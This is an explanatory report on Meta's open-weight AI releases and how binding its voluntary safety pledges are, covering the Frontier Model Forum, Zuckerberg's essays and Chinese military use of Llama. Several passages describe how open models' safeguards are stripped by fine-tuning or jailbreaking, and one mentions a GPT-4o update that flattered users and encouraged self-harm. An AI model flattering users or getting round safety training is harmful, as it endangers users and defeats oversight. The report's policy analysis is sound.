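# Meta's open-weight AI models and its safety pledges

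## Open weights, voluntary pledges, and what it means for a pledge to bind

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large AI models and has let anyone download many of them. It has also made public promises about AI safety. Since May 2024 it has joined an industry safety body, signed international commitments, and published rules under which it would withhold a model it judged too dangerous. No law required the promises of 2024. A company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a promise about which models it will release could matter a great deal. It is harder to establish whether Meta's promises did matter, because a company can fully keep a promise and still behave exactly as it would have without one.

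### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model generates its output. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

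In a closed release the developer keeps that file on its own servers. People reach the model through an app, a website or an API (a channel for requests from other software), and every request passes through the developer's systems. In an open release the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Meta often calls such models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developer releases the finished numbers without the training data or pipeline. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models. The many benefits they list include letting outside researchers inspect a model's internals and check the developer's claims,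 and letting an organisation with sensitive data run the model on its own premises.

In exchange, the developer loses control over the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could make the model harder to find by no longer distributing the file, but existing copies would stay in use unless the people running them chose to install a repaired version.

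The developer of a closed model can also ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how the model is used on other people's machines and has no accounts there to close. The developer can supply filters that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can turn them off.

That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken the refusals. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge are not much more robust. Researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users don't all need the skill to do this, because one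 competent team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Open and closed models differ partly in degree. People also get past closed models' safeguards with crafted prompts, and researchers have undone safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. It is unclear how long that will hold. CNA reported that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, although retraining a model of that size takes far more hardware than running it. The difference in recall is absolute, because a developer can release a closed model's weights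 at any time but can never take them back.

For an open-weight developer, then, the decision to release is the last point at which a safety pledge can make a difference to that model. A promise to watch for misuse or to suspend offenders covers only the copies that the developer hosts itself. Any other precaution has to come before release, and developers do have some:

- They can filter dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, though a user can still feed the missing information to the finished model, and Casper and colleagues cite one attempt, on gpt-oss, that did not work.
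- They can attack their own model first, fine-tuning it for harm to find out the worst that somebody else could get from it.
- They can release in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger threshold should be lower for an open release than for a closed one, since the same capability is riskier when nobody can control who uses it. But they also accept that an open model adds little risk if it only matches tools already cheap and available elsewhere. The added risk therefore depends largely on how an open model compares with its closed rivals, and the gap has narrowed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage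 points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

### Llama and Muse

Meta has released two families of models, Llama and Muse. It launched Llama in February 2023 and published the weights of successive versions. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, this gave Meta influence among developers, while rivals earned more by selling access. In June 2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. The reorganised unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, produced the Muse family. *Life After Llama* describes the first Muse model, Muse Spark, which was free to use on Meta's website and in its app, as a closed alternative to the Llama strategy. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark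 is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta then returned to downloadable weights with Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop. It released Muse Wonder as a closed model, which Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, described as the most capable since the overhaul.

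Meta made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023 and added two more pledges in May 2024. On 20 May, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for the safety of the most advanced models, announced that Meta and Amazon were joining. The next day, the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which set out the second pledge.

| Date | Pledge or release | Type |
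|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Meta joins the Frontier Model Forum | Pledge |
| 21 May 2024 | Meta signs the Seoul commitments | Pledge |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| 3 February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework) | Pledge |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
| 7 April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (the April 2026 framework) | Pledge, replacing the 2025 framework |
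| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| 29 September 2026 | Meta and five other companies sign a White House accord | Pledge |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

### Who can enforce a voluntary pledge

A voluntary pledge is a public statement, which no law requires, that a company will or will not do something. At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies pledged not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Such pledges carry no penalty for a breach. When a reporter asked President Trump whether the White House accord of September 2026 was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, as The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic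 and OpenAI* (2026) reported.

Voluntary pledges also usually lack monitoring. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier set of eight commitments, which Meta and six other companies made in July 2023 and nine more companies joined later. They broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. Meta was one of 11 companies that scored zero for protecting unreleased weights against theft. It may have done nothing, or it may have kept its protections secret for security reasons, and the commitments gave the public no way to find out which.

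The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can sometimes act when a company breaks a voluntary pledge. After the July 2023 announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC can pursue a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy or a speech. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State authorities have nearly identical powers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the agency has since warned AI companies that they must honour commitments to customers, however and wherever they made them. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed a broad investigation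 of AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts.

This may not be much of a threat to a company in Meta's position. The agency has to show that a statement was false or misleading to consumers, and Kelley Drye concedes that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave wiggle room. A promise to governments about catastrophic weapons is also quite different from a privacy policy. The Safe Harbor cases concerned companies that claimed to follow a rule while breaking it, whereas a company that publicly rewrites its rule and then follows the new version has probably not deceived anyone.

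### Four tests

A pledge binds a company if the company acts differently because of it. This is different from compliance, and scholars of international treaties have argued about the difference for decades. One school found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with the example of a school board member whose district's orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes at concerts than those in the district next door. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may be playing easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with their treaties only because they signed up to what they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's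 "depth", meaning how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it.

Deeper agreements need stronger threats to enforce them. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two rounds of retaliation, but beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even the threat of permanent retaliation is too weak. A company that promises to forgo a profitable release is similarly tempted to break its promise, and usually no partner has committed to retaliate if it does.

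Four questions help to sort Meta's pledges:

1. Wording: does the text forbid anything specific?
2. Cost: did Meta do something costly that it would not otherwise have done?
3. Endurance: did the rule survive when it became inconvenient?
4. Detection: would anyone outside Meta detect or punish a breach?

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Which models a commitment covers matters as much as what it promises. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released all its models without the commitments applying to any of them. Two months later, when more companies signed, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

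The cost test comes closest to the definition of binding, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what Meta would have done without signing. Downs and colleagues propose two rough substitutes: the state of affairs when the parties signed, and the trend in the years before. For Meta, both point to its habit of publishing Llama's weights. A departure from that habit counts as evidence for a pledge only if neither commercial interest nor law explains it equally well. For example, a company that withholds its weights in order to sell access has not given anything up because of its pledge.

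Pledges may not endure, because AI companies write and amend their own rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that the leading laboratories have built more safety measures than any law required, but that they revise their commitments unilaterally, under pressure from rivals who can save money by spending less on safety. A company can revise a rule in good faith when new evidence shows the rule was mistaken, so the endurance test is whether it loosened a clause that was about to constrain it. Timing is weak evidence of this. Meta's April 2026 framework, for example, is dated one day before the launch of Muse Spark. If a rule has never been inconvenient for the company, the endurance test gives no result.

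Whether outsiders can detect a breach depends partly on how Meta releases a model. Once Meta publishes the weights, any competent laboratory can test the model and compare the results with Meta's claims. Outsiders cannot test a model that Meta keeps back, and they can see how Meta decided that a model fell below a threshold only if Meta publishes the assessment. A high chance of discovery may deter a breach even without sanctions, as the treaty scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise held. But if outsiders discover a breach only after an open release, the weights are already public.

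A vague pledge that nobody can check might still bind a company that means it. Outsiders would just have very little to go on.

A pledge can pass some of the tests and fail others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company called Larkfield promises never to publish the weights of any model that scores above 90 percent on a named, public test of weapons knowledge. Its best model scores 30 percent, and its engineers expect to reach about 50 percent in three years. For those three years Larkfield publishes every model it builds, as it had always planned, and outside laboratories download each one, rerun the test and confirm the score is under the limit. The wording is exact, and outsiders would detect a breach. Larkfield has kept its pledge but has given up nothing to do so, and nobody knows what it would do if a model scored above 90 percent, because none has come near that score.

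In the fourth year, Larkfield builds a model that scores 60 percent and keeps the weights private because it wants to charge for access. Its chief executive tells reporters that the decision shows how seriously the company takes safety, but the pledge would have allowed the release. If Larkfield had set the limit at 40 percent and then withheld a model even though publishing it would have earned more, the pledge would have bound the company.

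## Zuckerberg's argument for open-source AI, 2024 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He returned to the subject in a short letter in July 2025 and a 6,500-word essay in August 2026. He uses "open source" to mean open weights. Meyer (2024) explained in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Llama fell short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term partly because Meta restricted how people could use the model.

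### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg began his argument with the history of Unix, an operating system. The big computer companies each used to develop their own closed version of it. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, started well behind those versions and became the standard. He expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in the role of Linux.

Much of the letter makes a commercial case. Developers could train Llama further on their own data without handing that data to another company, and no supplier could later change the terms on them. They could also run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of GPT-4o, by Zuckerberg's estimate. Meta had spent years building phone apps under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He thought Llama would stay competitive only if many other people built on it. Publishing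 a model would give rivals little advantage, he argued, because they would soon match it anyway. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so a free release cost it no revenue.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free, powerful model. Zuckerberg himself wrote something similar. His argument could still be right, but a commercial motive would have led Meta to publish Llama whether or not doing so was safe, and that motive would weaken if Meta began to charge for access.

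The safety part of the letter makes four claims:

- **Unintentional harm.** A system may hurt people although nobody running it meant it to. Zuckerberg put most worries about AI under this heading, including the science-fiction catastrophes, and thought open models safer here because many outsiders can examine them.
- **Intentional harm by individuals and small groups.** Governments and large institutions can run the same models on far more computing power. As long as everyone has models of a similar generation, the large actors can keep the small bad ones in check.
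- **Intentional harm by states.** A hostile state would steal a closed model anyway, because the file fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies guard it poorly. Closing American models would cost the United States its lead without keeping them from China.
- **The baseline.** Models learn from material that is already on the internet, so a tester should ask whether a model helps someone do more harm than a search engine would.

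Zuckerberg's safety conclusion depends mostly on his claim about individuals and small groups. Outside scrutiny can reveal a model's accidental faults, but it doesn't stop a person who wants to cause harm. The claim about theft concerns states and skilled spies, but a lone extremist who could never steal a model from a laboratory can still download a published one. The comparison with a search engine supports publishing a model only while the model is no more useful than search, and Zuckerberg wrote that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. Once that happens, the case for publishing depends on large institutions being able to stop small attackers because they have more computers.

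That is a strong assumption. It is fairly plausible for online fraud, where a bank can screen every transaction with the same kind of model that the fraudster uses, but much less so for a biological attack. Extra computing power may help to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

The theft claim also depends on how well companies protect their models, which they can change. In November 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, noted in *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investing heavily to prevent theft. Meta scored zero for protecting unreleased weights in the review by Wang and colleagues, so Zuckerberg's claim may have been accurate for Meta.

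### Caution in 2025

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI beyond human ability was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He added that this would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence, however, he wrote that a free society requires Meta to empower people as much as possible. He gave no example of a model that Meta would withhold and no test for identifying one.

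Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took Zuckerberg's statement as a hint that Meta might scale back its open releases. The policy was hardly new, because Meta had promised to withhold some models in its 2025 framework almost six months earlier. But Meta's business had changed. It had just bought its stake in Scale AI, and its new research team gave priority to models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Zuckerberg's statement could therefore reflect growing concern about misuse or preparations to sell access.

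### The 2026 essay

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, expands the passage about large and small actors into a general theory. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from a balance of power, and that no single AI could be benevolent to everyone because people want different things. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, saying that a single owner of a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems.

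These examples support wide access, which doesn't require open weights. A closed model that Meta offered free to billions of people would also give everyone an AI lawyer. With open weights, though, the supplier can't later withdraw the model, alter it or spy on its use. Zuckerberg has good reason to value that, but the same property also stops a developer from recalling a dangerous model.

Jeremy Daly's blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta* objects that Zuckerberg's essay presents a false choice between an elite controlling superintelligence and Meta giving it to everyone. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or make companies liable for the harm their products cause. Zuckerberg's essay does allow for some oversight, but he wants laboratories to work closely with government without a fixed review timetable.

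He also asks Washington for several things:

- It should not restrict open models, including foreign ones, since a ban would leave Americans with worse AI.
- It should ease the limits on training data, which he says put American laboratories at a disadvantage against foreign ones.
- It should protect distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, because people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe".
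- It should keep the export controls on chips and avoid any policy that delays American releases, even by a month.

The request on distillation was contentious. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, noted that the Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and that Anthropic had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing so. Freedom to distil helps companies that are behind more than the companies whose models they learn from, and Meta was behind in August 2026. Nolan suggested that Meta returned to open source partly to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

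One of Zuckerberg's commercial reasons from 2024, that an open release costs Meta no sales, has weakened. He announces in the essay that Meta will offer free versions of its AI and auction extra computing power to paying customers. Meta may still gain from open releases in other ways. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted a critic who favours shared access to AI as a defence against hacking, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone relied on systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones.

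### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta's public assurances about misuse have relied on its usage policy, the conditions that people accept when they download a model. A Reuters report of 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a case that tested this policy. It cited a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Other researchers, at a state aviation company, had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy radar.

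Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) called such terms "paper tigers", and Pomfret and Pang observed that Meta had few ways to enforce them on a public model.

It is less clear that ChatBIT did any harm. Reuters repeated the researchers' claim that ChatBIT beat models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identifies the competitor as Vicuna-13B, itself a modified Llama of the same size, and the tests as standard measures of translation and summarising. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little extra training data could achieve much. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

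Three days after the report, Nick Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He argued that the world would settle on an open standard for AI with or without the United States, so the standard should be American. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported that Meta was offering similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meyer doubted that Meta had assembled so many partners in a few days in response to Reuters. The announcement shows that Meta's policy had constrained American contractors, who needed its permission to use Llama for military work, but not the Chinese researchers, who had gone ahead without it.

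The policy also proved easy to change, because Meta had written the ban itself and could add an exception. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, cites the new exception in a discussion of Western companies that claim to hold ethical principles and then appear to ignore them.

Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* extends the complaint to ordinary crime. It cites one study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200, and another that found jailbroken versions of Llama 2 behind many of the hacking tools for sale on the dark web. Transformer, an AI news site, asked Meta how and how often it enforced its terms. Meta did not answer, and the site found no public case of enforcement.

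The best defence of Meta's position is that a licence does restrain established companies. Any service with more than 700 million users must ask Meta for a separate licence, and few companies of that size would risk ignoring this requirement. But the requirement protects Meta's business and offers little protection against an army or a criminal gang.

The episode undermines Montgomery's assurance more than it undermines Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, because his safety argument did not depend on the licence. He assumed that China would obtain American models one way or another, and concluded that the United States should stay ahead by building openly.

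### Whether defenders can keep pace

The comparison with Linux suggests one reason to expect defenders to win. When a program's code is public, anyone who finds a flaw can propose a repair, and after years of this the code becomes very hard to break. The Foundation for American Innovation replied that a language model doesn't improve in this way. It consists of vast arrays of numbers that nobody can read line by line, and it goes out of date before outsiders have had years to improve it. Linux users also install updates to fix flaws, but a criminal using Llama has no reason to switch to a safer version.

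Zuckerberg makes a somewhat different argument in the 2026 essay, that open models help defenders repair other software. He cites companies such as Hugging Face, which had recently used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during security incidents. This is decent evidence that defenders benefit, but it doesn't show whether they benefit more than attackers, who need only one unpatched system. Zuckerberg expects the question to be settled once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he proposes that laboratories give the government early versions of new models before training has finished, and lend engineers to protect critical infrastructure. His proposal implies that defenders need a head start, which for an open model must come before the weights are released.

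Zuckerberg is more hesitant about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that there are few precedents, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. By asking for faster approvals, he concedes that computing power alone would not protect people from a new disease.

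Another passage in the essay weakens the claim that whoever has more computers wins. Zuckerberg considers an AI that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. He writes that such a system could overpower everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing capacity. His answer is that several laboratories may get there at about the same time, and that companies should build enough capacity to keep most of it working for ordinary people. If efficiency can matter that much, a government with larger data centres could still lose to a smaller opponent.

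### The marginal-risk reply

Defenders of open models argue that, whoever wins such contests, a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do with other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "marginal risk" and defines it as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine was a simple version of this argument.

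In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) set out a method for assessing the risk that open models add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, assess the existing defences, produce evidence of the risk the open model adds, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties.

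ChatBIT illustrates both the method and its difficulty. The threat is that the PLA analyses intelligence better with Llama than without it. By November 2024 China had good models of its own, and the Foundation for American Innovation noted that DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on most tests. On that comparison, an old 13-billion-parameter Llama added very little. Meta made a similar point when it called the model outdated and its role irrelevant. But Meta had released that model in early 2023, and a developer has to judge a release by the alternatives available at the time. Llama may have saved Chinese laboratories some months of work if they had nothing as good then, but none of the reports settles this.

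Kapoor and Bommasani concluded that there was too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the risk was low either, though people sometimes read the conclusion that way. Two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing tools. They also warned that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because others may fine-tune the model afterwards.

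A more basic problem is that the baseline moves, because each new open model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes the comparison. If, for illustration, developers agreed to tolerate any release that raises some risk by 3 percent, ten such releases in a row would raise it by about 34 percent, although each stayed within the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about small increases that compound.

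OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much a risk assessment depends on what the model is compared with. Other leading open models did about as well on OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge, so on that measure its release changed little. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* also records that the best models on the test came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing gpt-oss-120b with a search engine, the baseline Zuckerberg proposed in 2024, might well have made its release look more worrying.

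### A model too dangerous to release

The Foundation for American Innovation believed that Meta had committed itself to publishing ever more powerful models indefinitely, citing Meta's lobbying against the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have authorised export controls on AI models. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, it could in effect have stopped American companies from releasing open weights. The foundation's inference is weak, because a company can oppose a government veto over its releases and still intend to hold some models back.

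In his own texts, Zuckerberg did not rule out withholding or delaying a model over safety risks. In 2024 he described testing models before release and reducing the risks found, though he did not say what Meta would do about a risk it could not reduce. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to choose what to open-source. In 2026 he promised to resume releasing "some" open models, and he gave Meta's board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He also wrote that American laboratories might do well to take more time over new risks when they are more than a few months ahead of foreign rivals, but that a delay could do more harm than good when the lead is short.

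But Zuckerberg also writes in the 2026 essay that withholding capabilities is not the long-term answer, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves. He says he would adjust the strategy on biological risk if harmful examples began to emerge. That plan is workable for a closed model, but for an open one the adjustment could affect only the next release, not the model that had caused the harm.

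Still, Zuckerberg could sign a promise to withhold a sufficiently dangerous model without contradicting his case for openness. He and his critics then disagree about how dangerous a model must be before Meta withholds it, which depends largely on the baseline for comparison. If the baseline is a search engine, Meta may have to withhold a model quite soon. But Meta may never have to withhold one if it uses the best open model already available as the baseline and continues to trail the leaders, however dangerous the models become.

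## Meta's membership of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Meta had made the White House commitments with all four earlier that month, but was not a founder of the Forum. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies said they would support safety research, identify good practice and set up secure ways to share information with each other and governments. They invited other companies to join if they developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute. They gave no reason for Meta's absence.

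Some people worried about catastrophic risks from AI took Meta's absence as a good sign. One commentator argued that the partnership must contain some commitment Meta was unwilling to make, so it could not be toothless, and later added that it might have been for show if Meta had joined and changed nothing. Another replied that nobody seemed to have shut Meta out, and hoped the company would improve its safety work and join later.

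The inference was weak because Meta may have declined to join, but it may also have failed to qualify. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced models then in existence. They also did not ask members to withhold any model or its weights. Other observers thought the forum would be ineffective with or without Meta. Futurism called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules through fines or prosecutions, and ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* quoted an expert who thought it would almost certainly fail.

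### Joining in May 2024

When the Frontier Model Forum admitted Meta and Amazon, it said both had been required to show that they were deploying frontier models or actively building toward them, and that they had a record of including safety measures in development. It expected them to help develop best practices and advance the science of AI safety. Clegg said Meta had long been committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem", and that the Forum would let it continue that work with industry partners.

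By Clegg's account, Meta joined to continue what it was already doing. Two months later it published the weights of Llama 3.1, as it had with earlier versions. That is close to the case the commentator had described in 2023, although outsiders would not have seen any change in Meta's internal testing. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* noted that critics had complained that the group's goals lacked specifics.

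### What a member has to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out criteria on capability, safety and contribution. On capability, a company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum has broadened its definition of a frontier model since 2023. Its *Our mission* page now defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leader by almost a year and still qualify. The Forum says it chose the wider definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

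The safety criterion is the most demanding. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must provide evidence that it reviews models for safety throughout their lifecycle, and that a review "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations.

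To meet the contribution criterion, a member commits to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. Members' fees pay for the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). An equal share for each of the six members in 2025 would have been $500,000, and Meta spent more than 28,000 times that amount on its stake in Scale AI.

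None of the criteria covers the release of weights. The clause about delay or suspension comes closest, but it only requires a process that could hold a model back and doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before it has to be held back. Suspension would also have little effect on an open model, because Meta cannot recall published weights.

The criteria also contain no procedure for expelling a member that stops meeting them. The founders planned a charter, which may include one. Even then, Meta's fellow members would presumably decide whether to expel it, because a board of company representatives oversees the Forum and its executive director, Chris Meserole. Polina Zvyagina, the company's director of AI policy and governance, held Meta's seat on the board when the Forum published its 2025 annual report. In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board of people with diverse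 backgrounds, but the Forum's 2026 account of its governance lists only the director and the members' board.

### Briefs and grants

Much of the Forum's public work is advice on assessing and managing risk. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and all but two of the briefs appeared after Meta joined. They cover subjects such as how to test a model for biological dangers, where to set thresholds and how to use outside assessors. No title mentions open weights, although this is where Meta's approach to release differed most from the founders'.

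Some of the briefs may have influenced Meta. The Forum published one on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025. Meta published its own framework between the two, on 3 February. However, Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments, which called for such a framework, so it might have written one without the Forum's encouragement.

The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants, began in late 2023, before Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum credits the money to its four founding companies and to philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, and does not list Meta. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025.

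One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio developed to test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus experiments. It has 322 questions, illustrated with original micrographs and photographs. SecureBio's data is open to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so Meta would not need Forum membership to use it.

Meta's visible contributions are its fees, its representative on the board and its signature on the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Its staff may well have done more in the working groups, but the annual report does not attribute any brief to a particular company. The Forum has been more specific about Anthropic and OpenAI, saying that before the agreement it tried out briefings based on Anthropic's published research on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's reports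 on people who misuse its models.

### Sharing information about threats

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers information of three kinds:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, such as new jailbreaks or ways to corrupt its training data.
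- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Only members can take part, and sharing is voluntary. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of exchange from incident reporting, in which a company gives formal notice. A member that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may tell the others, but the Forum has not described any duty to do so.

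The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used it to develop guidance on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The update does not say which company supplied what, which is understandable for a confidential channel but leaves Meta's part unknown.

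A warning about a jailbreak is more useful to Meta before an open release than after it, because Meta can't fix the copies that other people run.

### The dispute over distillation

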